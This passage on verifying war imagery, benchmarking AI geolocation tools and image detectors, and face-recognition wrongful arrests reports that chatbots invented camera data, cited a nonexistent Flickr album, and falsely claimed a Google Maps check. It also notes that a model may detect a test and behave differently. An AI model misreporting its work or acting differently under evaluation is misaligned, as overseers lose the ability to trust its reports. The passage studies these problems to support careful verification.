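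The photograph was authentic, but it did not prove the claim in Araghchi's caption that more than 160 girls had died. Human Rights Watch counted at least 100 new grave locations in aerial imagery from 2 March but could not confirm that all of them were for people killed at the school. It also could not safely interview witnesses because of Iran's internet shutdown. Its researchers collected 82 names from an official list and other sources, such as writing on caskets. At least 63 of the names appeared to belong to children, and the official list included boys, women and men, so the names suggest that the caption's claim was wrong.

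### The Borhan Street video

The checks on the Minab photograph all agreed, but those on a video of an Israeli strike in Tehran did not. On 15 June 2025, two explosions hit the Tajrish area, in and around Borhan Street. Airwars, which records civilian harm in conflicts, cites Iranian media reports that the second explosion killed 12 civilians, injured more than 50 and damaged a water main. Security-camera footage later showed a fireball at an intersection and cars flying into the air.

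The WITNESS staff at the Reuters Institute date the video's release to the day of the strikes. But The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* reported that state television aired what appears to be the same footage the following month. Ynet's *Cars in Quds Square flew into the air* also covered it after the war had ended and noted that nobody had verified it. A later release would have left someone weeks to alter the recording. The public version was a film of a screen playing the security footage, so investigators did not have the original file.

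Experts still disagree about whether the video is genuine. Several fact-checkers and forensic experts judged that it was. They matched its buildings with the real street and compared the scene with other verified footage, and one investigator worked out the coordinates of both strikes. The AI-detection specialists whom WITNESS consulted were less convinced. They saw blurring in parts of the frame that could be a sign of inpainting, in which software replaces part of a picture with generated material. They also thought the blast affected motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally.

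Much of the disagreement comes from combining three claims: that the event happened, that the place matches, and that the recording is authentic. Other footage of the strikes supports the claim that the event happened, and the matching buildings support the location. Neither shows whether someone altered the middle of the frame, so both groups of experts could be right about what they examined. The signs of alteration are ambiguous because filming a screen and compressing the result can blur a genuine recording. The original file or a second camera's footage of the same seconds might settle whether the recording is authentic, but another detector's score probably wouldn't.

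Shortly afterwards, during the same war, Israel's foreign minister posted a clip of the gates of Tehran's Evin prison blowing apart. Israel really had struck the prison, and the gates in the clip matched real footage of the entrance, which according to DW helped to mislead many users and media outlets. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the clip was likely AI-made, because it contained still images of the gates from an article published in 2021. This is better evidence than the oddities in the Borhan Street video, since anyone can compare the old images with the clip.

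The Minab school strike also had its own fake. A picture of parents leaning over children's body bags spread widely, and a British member of parliament, Zarah Sultana, was among those who shared it. Full Fact found that the account behind the earliest known copy had described it as an AI-generated image, shared "symbolically". Siwei Lyu, the deepfake researcher, pointed out that several burial shrouds carried identical portraits. The cases compare as follows:

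| | The event happened | The place matches | The recording is authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab cemetery photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Borhan Street video | Yes | Yes | Experts disagree |
| Evin prison video | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Minab funeral picture | Yes | Not established | No |

Keeping the columns separate helps prevent two mistakes. People accepted the Evin clip because the strike was real, and people can also doubt a real event because a picture of it was fake. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated picture of bloodied streets in Tehran, supposedly from the government's killing of protesters that January. Alimardani and Rigot argue that when this fake was exposed, it helped the Iranian government dismiss genuine records of the killings.

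An authentic recording can still be used to support a misleading claim. In May 2025 a video showed people in Gaza cheering at an aid site run by the US- and Israeli-backed Gaza Humanitarian Foundation. Some viewers called it AI-generated, but Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot describe the video as real footage used to suggest that Palestinians welcomed an organisation they had strong reasons to distrust.

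### What checking costs

A lead can be useful even when it takes a lot of work to check, as Full Fact's *From London to Java* (2025) illustrates. A post on X claimed that a video of women in niqabs walking past a brick wall came from London. Reverse image search led to a copy on TikTok tagged at an Islamic boarding school in Temboro, on the Indonesian island of Java. The two accounts disagreed and neither had proved its location, so the fact-checkers wanted to find the wall.

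The fact-checkers asked ChatGPT for coordinates, using stills from a similar compilation that showed more of the surroundings. Its coordinates led to a Street View match for one of those clips, outside the school's dormitories. But the disputed video did not match that spot or anywhere nearby, and neither ChatGPT nor the other models they tried could find the right place. The fact-checkers listed what they could see, including an entrance set at an angle and a tiled building with green lintels, and compared it with satellite images of Temboro. ChatGPT's lead had made Temboro more plausible, but it took hours of manual searching to find the street, on the east side of the campus.

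Finding an answer can be much harder than confirming it. In New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), a reporter spent about 30 minutes on Google Earth and OpenStreetMap, looking along a boulevard in Minab for the school in the aftermath video. The reporter had a rough idea of the coordinates when a Telegram post turned up with someone else's geolocation, which matched the trees, the curb and the building to a satellite image. Confirming that match took far less effort than continuing the search would have. The post was a lead, as a chatbot's answer would be, and the reporter could check it against the satellite image without having to trust the stranger.

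Suppose finding the answer unaided takes time F, checking a suggestion takes time C, and the suggestion is right with probability p. Someone who checks the suggestion first, and searches only if it fails, takes C + (1 − p)F on average, so checking first saves time whenever C is less than pF. If the search would take two hours and the check takes five minutes, the suggestion is worth checking as long as it is right more than about 4% of the time. If a reverse image search would find the answer in five minutes anyway, a five-minute check can't save any time.

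So a poor tool can be worth using on hard problems, while even a good one can waste time on easy ones, such as the Tow Center's photographs, which reverse image search could trace. The formula leaves out the benefit of leads that are wrong but close, as in Temboro. It also favors the tool by assuming that checks catch every wrong suggestion and that wrong suggestions don't distort the search that follows.

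The reply fails when checking is no easier than searching. A picture of a bare room or an empty field may have no street view to compare it with, so a suggested location barely helps the investigator. The reply also fails for claims that something is absent. When a chatbot quotes a damaging sentence from a long court file, an investigator can find it in seconds, but confirming the chatbot's claim that the file contains nothing else of interest requires reading the whole file. Overseers of AI systems have the same problem. An assistant that reports a bug can supply an input that crashes the program, and anyone can run it, but there is no equally easy way to check a report that the program has no bugs.

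Some quick checks can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. A wrecked kitchen in Ukraine looks enough like a wrecked kitchen in Morocco to pass a hurried comparison, and matching buildings were not enough to show whether the Borhan Street video was authentic. Such checks save time but may leave the investigator more confident in a mistake.

### What fact-checkers ask of their tools

How much explanation fact-checkers want depends on how they use a tool's output. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents in June and July 2024. Several used software that scans social media or live debates for claims worth checking, and most had little interest in how it worked. A bad suggestion from such software wastes only a moment's reading. They wanted much more explanation from tools that retrieve evidence or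 give verdicts.

The fact-checkers' first concern was primary sources, such as court documents, official data and original recordings. A Polish fact-checker explained that his team doesn't cite a secondhand news report if it can reach the original source. Automated systems mostly draw on news articles, Wikipedia and existing fact-checks, partly because these are easier to process. In an earlier evaluation that Warren and colleagues cite, professional journalists judged that only 58% of the evidence sentences retrieved by one tool were relevant to the claim.

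They also wanted a tool to point to something specific. Another fact-checker in Poland asked for timestamps and screenshots of the moments where a video looked altered, so that she could inspect them herself and then show them to readers. With these, she could check several leads in seconds instead of having to take one verdict on trust.

Interviewees liked percentages less. One asked what the difference between 65% and 74% confidence meant. Another would have liked a tool that gave a reason for its 70% confidence, such as a key report coming from a scientist with several retracted papers, because the reason would tell him what to look up. But a fact-checker in India, who had been about 50% sure that an item was AI-generated, became more confident after seeing a detector's score. He was treating the score as evidence, although it gave him nothing new to inspect. Some interviewees ran an item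 through several detectors, which helps only if the detectors don't make the same mistakes.

All ten interviewees stressed that readers should be able to retrace a published fact-check. Some avoided paid detectors so that readers could run the same tool. Rerunning a detector is a weaker kind of replication than following a link to a database, because a matching score shows that the fact-checker reported the result honestly, but not that the result was right. The interviewees also described their research as messy and their articles as a straight path through it, so readers may never see the searches that failed.

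The study recorded what ten people wanted but did not test whether getting it would make them more accurate. Jain and colleagues, however, have run an experiment in which raters saw evidence without a verdict. Some of the requests also conflict. Three interviewees would accept an explanation that was easy to show to readers even if the tool had reached its verdict another way, but an American journalist who trains others worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology", as Copilot did in the Tow Center's test.

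How a tool found a specific clue matters less than it seems, because the reader can check the clue directly. If the tool flags a warped face 12 seconds into a video, the reader can look at that moment and see whether the face is warped. The tool's method matters much more when it reports that it searched five archives and found no earlier copy, because the reader has no copy to inspect.

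## How often a tool is wrong, and what its verdict is worth

When a tool gives an answer with nothing to inspect, the best guide to its reliability is its record on other cases. Investigators can build that record by running the tool on cases whose answers they already know and counting the mistakes. The Tow Center's photograph test was a known-answer test of this kind.

*Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?*, a Bellingcat article by Dennis Kovtun, describes an informal 2023 test that shows why the tester needs to know the answers. Kovtun gave Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard photographs from Edmonton and Ottawa and told them the city and date. Neither recognised Edmonton's City Hall until he described its pyramid-shaped roof. For a street corner in Ottawa, Bing invented camera data, as Copilot later did in the Tow Center's test. Bing also cited a nonexistent Flickr album and gave coordinates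 that were a few hundred metres off. Kovtun wrote that he could tell one of Bard's answers was roughly right only because he knew the area.

### Bellingcat's geolocation trials

In June 2025 Bellingcat ran a much larger test on 25 of its staff's holiday photographs, taken on every continent in places ranging from cities to remote countryside. The photographs were unpublished, so a tool couldn't succeed just by finding a captioned copy. *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (The Map Room, 2025) reports that Bellingcat tried 20 models, for 500 tests in all, and used Google Lens as a control. A few ChatGPT models, led by OpenAI's o4-mini-high, narrowly beat Google Lens, and every other model did worse. Ranking the chatbots without the control would not have shown investigators whether the best one was worth switching to from the tool they already had.

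Bellingcat repeated the trial two months later with 24 models, and GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reprints its account. The team dropped five photographs because they had appeared in the article on the first round, where a model could have found the answers. Each response got a score from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for an accurate and specific place such as a neighbourhood or a trail. That scale can't score a confident wrong answer lower than a refusal, although the wrong answer may do an investigator more harm.

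The ranking had changed, and Google's AI Mode, a chatbot built into its search engine, now came first. Grok 4 scored slightly higher than Grok 3 on average but stayed behind older versions of Gemini and GPT. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, even in its "Thinking" and "Pro" modes. One test photograph showed a Ferris wheel behind the dunes at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. In June, most of the older models had identified the right country, and many had picked Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro placed the beach in France, and only AI Mode identified Noordwijk.

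GPT-5 had come first in the Tow Center's test that same month. The two results are compatible, because GPT-5 appeared to use reverse image searches, which could find the Tow Center's published photographs but not Bellingcat's unpublished ones. So a tool's good record on one task may be weak evidence of how well it will do on a similar one. The name of the underlying model isn't enough to predict performance either. AI Mode ran on a version of Gemini 2.5, yet it did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in Deep Research mode.

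*Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) describes a harder round that Bellingcat ran that year, which used 52 unpublished photographs and asked for a single set of coordinates for each. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 kilometres, and several models placed at least ten within one kilometre. The photographs and scoring differ from those of 2025, so the two rounds' scores are not directly comparable. Still, chatbots have clearly improved since Kovtun's test, in which they struggled with a famous building even when the city was known.

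A point within 25 kilometres is an excellent lead, but an investigator still has to find the street. A few of the failures were easy to see because the tool gave no location. GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, rejected four photographs as unsuitable, and a Mistral model rejected one for lack of information.

### How the score changes the ranking

Postma and Ramalho scored the distances in two ways. One score came from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a Google Street View scene. This score suits someone who needs to know the region, because it separates a miss of 200 kilometres from one of 2,000 but gives nearly the same points for 500 metres and five kilometres. The other score suits someone who needs the street. It is logarithmic, so cutting an error from five kilometres to 500 metres counts as much as cutting it from 500 kilometres to 50.

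The choice of measure can change which tool ranks first. For 澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), fact-checkers at the Chinese news site known in English as The Paper gave six tools ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each from a different country. ChatGPT had the smallest median error, 0.39 kilometres, but GeoSeer and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, beat it on total GeoGuessr points. ChatGPT placed six pictures within a kilometre and missed three by more than 25 kilometres, while GeoSeer and Doubao were less exact but more consistent. An investigator who intends to check every location on a map might well prefer ChatGPT. The fact-checkers warned that the order could easily change in another test, because they used only ten pictures and a single run.

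A median can also hide an important difference. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had almost identical median errors on 6,000 Flickr photographs, 384 and 385 kilometres. But Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of the photographs within a kilometre of where they were taken, while Sonnet 5 placed 9.9%.

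Anthropic's best model in that test, Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 kilometres. The company compared this with 151 kilometres for the top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players and concluded that models were approaching superhuman ability, the claim that prompted Bellingcat's 2026 round. However, the players could turn and move around in Street View scenes, while the models got one still photograph from Flickr for each location. Being able to look around should have helped the players, which makes the models' result more impressive, but the Flickr photographs may have been easier in other ways. A firmer comparison would test people and models on the same scenes.

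### Right answers with wrong reasons

*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison and scored the reasons as well as the answers. Three expert GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion Radu Casapu, wrote 800 explanations for 500 Street View scenes. In one example of Casapu's reasoning (Georgia Tech, 2026), a house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal, and trees like eucalyptus narrowed that to northern Portugal or Galicia. The flat, wide signposts pointed to Galicia, because they are common in Spain but not in Portugal.

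To score a model's explanation, the team compared it with an expert's explanation of the same scene. Precision (P) measures how well the model's points match the expert's, and recall (R) measures how much of the expert's explanation the model covered. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), is high only when both are high. A language model did the matching, and the team checked it against human graders.

The best models were close to the experts at naming the right country. Casapu was right 97.3% of the time, the weakest of the three experts 90.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.2%. The gap was wider for explanations, where experts scored about 57 against one another and the best model, GPT-4.1, scored about 44. GPT-4.1 named the right country only 77.8% of the time, far less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

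The small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) did much worse. Llama 3.2 got the country right in 58.4% of scenes, but its explanations scored only 24 for how closely they matched the experts'. That is only slightly better than the baseline of 18, which Talreja and colleagues got by telling a language model the city and country and having it invent an explanation without seeing the picture.

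These scores measure how closely a model's reasons match an expert's, which isn't the same as whether they are true. A model could rely on sound clues that the expert left out, and the experts' own score of 57 shows how often good explanations differ. The automatic scores were also typically about 12 points away from the human graders'. Averaging over 800 explanations removes much of the random error but not any consistent bias toward the way experts write. A judge that could see the photograph agreed less well with the human graders, although the team had expected it to catch more invented details.

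The individual explanations are more convincing evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine and reported that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact location, but it had no access to Google Maps or any other tool. James Hays, who co-wrote the study, told Georgia Tech that the features models invent often fit the correct answer. He suspects that models recognise the place from many cues at once and then look for reasons to support that answer.

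If Hays is right, a model's explanation is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct, because a model that picks a place first can give equally plausible reasons for a right place and a wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a Czech road in Germany, citing a roadside post with an orange reflector, which it described as the standard German design. This sounds like expert reasoning, and the only readers who could tell otherwise are those who know European road posts and so hardly need the model.

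When a tool gives wrong reasons for its answers, it is also harder to predict where it will stop working. The experts sometimes used quirks of Street View, such as the camera car or the image quality. A model that relied on the same quirks could score well on the test and fail on a witness's phone video. Investigators would see the problem if the model explained its answer accurately, but not if it made up a reason about architecture.

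An unexplained answer can still be useful. People trust a thermometer without an explanation of each reading because someone has tested it in the conditions in which they use it. They could similarly trust a geolocation tool on pictures like those it was tested on. A tool's stated reasons matter most when a new case differs from the tested ones, and investigators get many such cases.

### Five detectors and 45 images

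AI-image detectors usually give a verdict with few reasons or none, so their error rates matter even more. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports NewsGuard's test of five detectors in April and May 2026. NewsGuard took 15 authentic images of the war in Iran from news organisations and Google Earth, then used AI tools to make two altered versions of each, for a total of 45 images. The light version improved the lighting and blurred parts of the background. The heavy version changed the image's meaning, for example by adding a missile strike to a picture of a ship. NewsGuard counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI-generated".

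| Detector | Real images flagged (of 15) | Heavily altered images flagged (of 15) | Lightly altered images flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 12 | 14 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 14 | 12 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 15 | 13 |
| Hive | 0 | 9 or 11 | 4 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Hive's entry is uncertain because Blachez and colleagues give its result both as nine images and as 73.33%, which would be 11.

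The five detectors raised ten false alarms in 75 checks of real images, or 13.3%. The two that raised none also missed the most heavy alterations. This is partly because of where their thresholds are set. A detector gives each picture a score, and its maker or user decides how high the score must be to count as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more altered pictures but usually causes more false alarms. Some detectors are also better than others. AI or Not caught every heavy alteration and flagged only one real image, so it did better than ScamAI and ZeroGPT on both measures.

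Whether a detector is wrong to flag a lightly altered picture, such as Ro Khanna's football photograph, depends on what the detector is meant to find. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that his company classifies such pictures as AI-manipulated, while Sightengine's founder said its base model looks for fully generated or heavily edited images. Differences like these help explain why at least one detector gave a different answer from the others on 35 of the 45 images.

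The companies' own accuracy figures are a poor substitute for such a test. ScamAI advertises a detection accuracy of 95.3% on its website, but it was right on only 21 of the 30 real and heavily altered images (70%). AI or Not got 29 of the 30 right, close to its advertised 98.9%. ZeroGPT's chief executive said that unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can trigger false alarms, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these. A detector can therefore match its advertised accuracy on ordinary pictures and still do badly on the ones investigators care about most.

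### What an alarm is worth

ZeroGPT flagged 14 of 15 heavily altered images and three of 15 real ones. How likely an alarm is to be right depends on these rates and also on what share of the pictures an investigator checks are altered.

Suppose investigators check 150 pictures, of which 15 are altered. At the rates in NewsGuard's test, ZeroGPT would flag 14 of the altered pictures and 27 of the 135 real ones, a fifth. Only 14 of the 41 flagged pictures, or 34%, would be altered. If 75 of the 150 were altered instead, ZeroGPT would, at the same rates, flag 70 of those and 15 of the real ones, and 82% of the flagged pictures would be altered.

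The general formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. If p is the share of altered pictures, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of real pictures that it flags, then

P(altered, given an alarm) = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

An easier way to apply the same rule mentally is to multiply the odds before the alarm by s/f. For ZeroGPT, s/f is 14/3, or about 4.7. If a tenth of the pictures are altered, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to about 4.7 to 9, which is again 34%.

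Choosing p takes judgement. A p of one quarter, close to the share of AI-generated falsehoods in Full Fact's work, would make ZeroGPT's alarms right about 61% of the time. This is only a rough starting point, because Full Fact checks written claims as well as pictures. For a photograph from a known photographer who can supply the original file, p should be much lower, so an alarm on it deserves less belief than the same alarm on an anonymous picture from a new account. The investigator's usual questions about who made a picture and how it reached them therefore also help interpret a detector's result.

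The absence of a flag is also informative. If a tenth of the 150 pictures were altered, ZeroGPT would leave 109 unflagged, and only one of those would be altered. Sightengine is less useful for clearing pictures, because it missed ten of the 15 heavy alterations. If half the pictures were altered, 40% of those it left unflagged would be altered.

All these numbers rest on a tiny sample. Three false alarms on 15 real images give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 48% for the true false-alarm rate. If a tenth of the pictures are altered, the chance that a picture ZeroGPT flags really is altered could then be anywhere from 18% to 71%, even if the catch rate is exactly right.

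Sightengine raised no false alarms on 15 real pictures, but that is too small a test to show that its alarms can be trusted. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of real pictures would pass the same test almost half the time. If Sightengine had that error rate, and a tenth of the pictures were again altered, only about 43% of its alarms would be right. Hive also raised no false alarms on NewsGuard's real images, yet it labelled an authentic video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café as likely AI-generated, with a probability of 96.9%. X users cited that verdict. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit to the background caused the error.

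The detector produced that 96.9% without any information about the café or about other footage filmed there, which confirmed that the video was authentic. The figure is therefore not the chance that the video was fake, though many people would read it that way. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) warns that such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what the detector's makers trained it on and when they last updated it.

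The same arithmetic applies to an assistant that reviews code for an overseer. If one change in a hundred contains a security hole, and the assistant has ZeroGPT's error rates, fewer than one in 20 of its alarms will point to a real hole. The assistant may still be worth using, since it would catch most of the holes and the overseer could ignore about four-fifths of the changes. But someone has to check the alarms, and a reviewer who has dismissed 20 in a row may check the next one less carefully.

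### When a good record stops applying

A test result describes only the version tested. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the option to choose older models such as o4-mini-high. An investigator who had picked that model because of Bellingcat's June results lost access to it within two months, and the replacement was worse at the task. After complaints, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, but not the models that had done best at geolocation. For an AI assistant, a change to its instructions or search tool could matter as much as a new model, and users may not hear about it. The remedy is to keep a set of test cases and rerun them after every change, and at regular intervals to catch unannounced changes.

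Test cases also become less useful once the questions and answers are online. A model may learn them in training or find them by searching, and its score then partly measures whether it has seen the answers. But investigators' own standards favour publishing everything so that others can repeat the work. Bellingcat printed five of its 25 photographs and so gave them up as test cases. Keeping the rest private protects the test, but outsiders then have to take more of the result on trust.

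Testers can check for leaks. Anthropic's Flickr photographs came from a public collection, so the company also tested its models on pictures from after their knowledge cutoff and found a similar spread of results. In a separate test, models had to work out where Twitter users lived from posts in a public dataset. To see whether the models had memorised the dataset, Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users. They did no better than if they had always guessed New York, which is good evidence that they weren't recalling the answers.

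Even a fresh, private test can be too easy. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten models and found that they located pictures better in North America and Western Europe than in less well-documented regions. Their success depended largely on recognising cities, outdoor street scenes and landmarks. An investigator who tested a tool on photographs from European city breaks would therefore overestimate how well it could locate a village in Sudan. Bellingcat's holiday photographs included remote places, but none contained a planted false street sign like the one WITNESS staff added to their picture of the Valencia floods.

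Testers can't reliably correct for this by judging the difficulty of each photograph. Before their test, the fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻 ranked their ten photographs from easiest to hardest. They rated a photograph of a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles easiest, since it showed a landmark and a clear bus-stop sign. That photograph came seventh in the tools' combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. The tools did best on a picture from Spain that the fact-checkers had ranked in the middle, which all six located to within a kilometre.

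AI assistants are also hard to test because overseers most want help with work they can't judge themselves. A known-answer test needs cases somebody has already solved, and those may be easier for the assistant too. Overseers can instead hide known faults in real work, such as a deliberate bug in a long code change, and count how many the assistant finds. This tests the assistant on realistic material, but a bug someone planted may be easier to find than one nobody noticed. A capable model may also detect a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

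## When a second opinion adds something

A second tool is a natural check when one tool's alarm is weak evidence, but it can repeat the first tool's mistake. Gemini, for example, gave the video of the Glasgow fire the same false date as ChatGPT.

Two checks are independent if whatever makes one err doesn't make the other more likely to err. In terms of probability, if you already know the truth about an item, learning that the first check got it wrong doesn't change the chance that the second did too. Blur in a photograph can cause errors in two image detectors at once, but it can't affect what a neighbour saw from her window. She may be mistaken or lying, but the blur won't be the reason, so her account can corroborate the picture in a way that another detector can't.

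How often two tools agree is a poor guide to whether they share a weakness. If their errors are independent and each is right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of items, so they will agree often even without one. Tools that often disagree can also share a weakness. NewsGuard's five detectors gave conflicting verdicts on most of the images, but two of them could still tend to fail on the same high-contrast pictures. To find out, a tester has to check whether one tool does unusually badly on the items the other gets wrong.

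### What a second flag is worth

Suppose a detector flags 90% of fake pictures and 20% of real ones, and an investigator thinks a picture has a 10% chance of being fake. Out of 1,000 such pictures, the detector flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 180 of the 900 real ones, so a flag raises the investigator's estimate from 10% to 33%.

Now the investigator runs the 270 flagged pictures through a second detector with the same rates and independent errors. It flags 81 of the 90 fakes but only 36 of the 180 real pictures, so 69% of the pictures flagged by both detectors are fake. If the second detector is just the first one under another brand name, the investigator still sees two alarms for a picture, but the second detector has flagged all 270 again and the share that are fake is still 33%.

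In the odds form of Bayes' rule, each independent flag multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so two flags raise them from 1:9 to 1:2 and then to 9:4. The second multiplication is valid only if the second detector flags 20% of the real pictures that the first one has already flagged. If the first detector flagged those pictures because they were blurred, a second detector with the same weakness might flag half of them, and two flags would then mean a 47% probability that the picture is fake. A tester can't get this rate from the second detector's overall accuracy, but can measure it by saving the first detector's false alarms on known cases and running the second detector on them.

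### The lookalike in the lineup

Some of the best-documented failures of a second opinion come from police use of face recognition. A detective searches a database, often of mug shots, for faces like an unknown suspect's. An officer picks one of the matches and puts that photograph in a lineup with "fillers", photographs of people who are not suspects. If a witness picks the same person, it looks as if a computer and a human have each identified him.

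After watches were stolen from a shop, Michigan's software returned hundreds of possible matches for a man in the security footage, and a trained state examiner chose Robert Williams. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes her later testimony that she "loved" his facial hair growth pattern and the thickness of his lips. Detroit police then showed a witness a lineup that included Williams, and in January 2020 they arrested him for a crime he had not committed. The city eventually paid him $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

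The witness's identification could not confirm the software's match because the software had chosen Williams for his resemblance to the thief. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, told the Post that a match may look so much like the culprit that many people couldn't tell them apart. "Of course they're going to pick him," he said. Williams's lawyer, Philip Mayor, called the result a "rigged lineup" in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

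Some invented numbers show how much weaker the evidence becomes. Suppose a witness picks the real offender from a lineup 60% of the time. If police suspect an innocent man because of his car, he looks no more like the offender than the fillers do, and the witness might pick him 10% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If police suspect him because facial recognition software matched his face, he probably resembles the offender, and the witness might pick him 50% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, even though the witness's eyesight and memory are just as good.

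Police can contaminate a lineup further by how they run it. In St. Louis, a detective ran a blurry still of a man in a hood and surgical mask through the software, which suggested Christopher Gatlin, among others. The victim, a security guard with a brain injury from the attack, told officers he remembered very little. According to the Post, he put Gatlin's photograph in the discard pile and pointed to another man. Instead of accepting that choice, an officer asked him to imagine the men in a stocking cap, and he then picked Gatlin. That identification was the only evidence when police filed their complaint, and Gatlin spent 16 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. A judge who watched the recording threw out the identification immediately.

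The Post examined 23 police departments with detailed records and found that 15 had arrested people after a software match without any independent evidence against them. Its reporters identified eight wrongful arrests. Fortune (2025), citing the same investigation, reports that police had failed to check alibis in six of them. By spring 2026, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had listed 14 people whom US police wrongfully arrested after a false match, at least seven of them through a tainted lineup. We can't estimate from these cases how often matches are wrong, because few departments keep records of their searches and no one has independently tested the software under the conditions in which police use it.

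Better evidence was often available. DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed away from Nijeer Parks, whom police arrested in New Jersey in 2019. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Height, fingerprints and alibis are useful checks on a face match because a resemblance between two faces can't make them wrong. When federal investigators used face recognition after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, they also gathered phone location data and social media posts, and the Post doesn't count those prosecutions among the failures.

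One of the Post's eight cases went wrong for a different reason. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau for cashing a fraudulent cheque worth $36,000. The software had correctly identified him as the man in the bank's video, but the bank's investigator had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau had been in the branch that day to cash a genuine cheque for $1,500. Other face recognition systems would also have correctly identified him, so consulting them would not have exposed the mistake, but checking the time stamp on the transaction would have. An independent check therefore has to cover the material that the tools receive as well as the tools.

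### Detroit's rules

The settlement of Williams's lawsuit, which includes the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), bound Detroit police to new rules. Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence independent of the software match already links the suspect to the crime. To make an arrest, detectives need more than a match and a lineup identification, such as DNA or phone data.

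Other rules cover the lineup itself. The officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect, and must show them one at a time. The lineup may not reuse the photograph that the software found. Only witnesses who saw the offender in person may view the lineup, and nobody may tell them about the software. These rules would have prevented much of what happened to Gatlin, since an officer who doesn't know which one is the suspect can't steer a witness towards him. But a lookalike will still resemble the offender in a new photograph, and only the requirement for independent evidence addresses that problem.

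The rules also require a second examiner and a supervisor to approve each match. Both look at the same two faces as the first examiner, so they can catch a careless comparison but not a close resemblance between strangers. Examiners must also record on the form how many other photographs of the matched person were in the database, which may be more useful. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) explains that the search could have returned these photographs but didn't. If the database held five other photographs of a man and the software picked out only one, the match may owe more to the lighting or the angle than to his face.

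Written policy alone had not worked. Most of the arrests the Post found broke the departments' own rules on corroborating matches. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, although he was not at the bank when someone presented it. The department's policy, which his complaint cites, treats a match only as a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit go ahead, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

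Detroit's rules have more force because a court can enforce them for four years. The police also had to audit their cases back to 2017 and tell prosecutors about any arrest that lacked independent evidence. Yu and Wessler's list contains three Detroit arrests from before the settlement and none from after it. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since three arrests in four years was already a low rate and a wrongful arrest can take years to become public.

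Overseers can apply the blind lineup fairly directly by hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second reviewer, human or AI. If the second reviewer reads the verdict before looking at the work, any agreement partly reflects that verdict. Hiding it takes no extra effort, but it doesn't help if the first reviewer also chose which parts of the work the second would see.

### One source, repeated

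A single match can come to look like several sources as people pass it on. In 2019 and 2020, somebody impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list, and an unidentified member ran it through face recognition and replied with the name Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. According to Yu and Wessler, the investigator told police in the first county that the match came from software, but then told the other two counties only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams and that she was a suspect in the first county's case.

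So one search by an unknown person led to three sets of charges, and the later detectives had less chance than the first to notice how weak the evidence was. Williams had never been to Maryland. In a July 2021 interview, she offered to take a polygraph test and said relatives could give her an alibi, but the officer told her she wasn't telling the truth, The Daily Record (2026) reports. She spent six months in jail.

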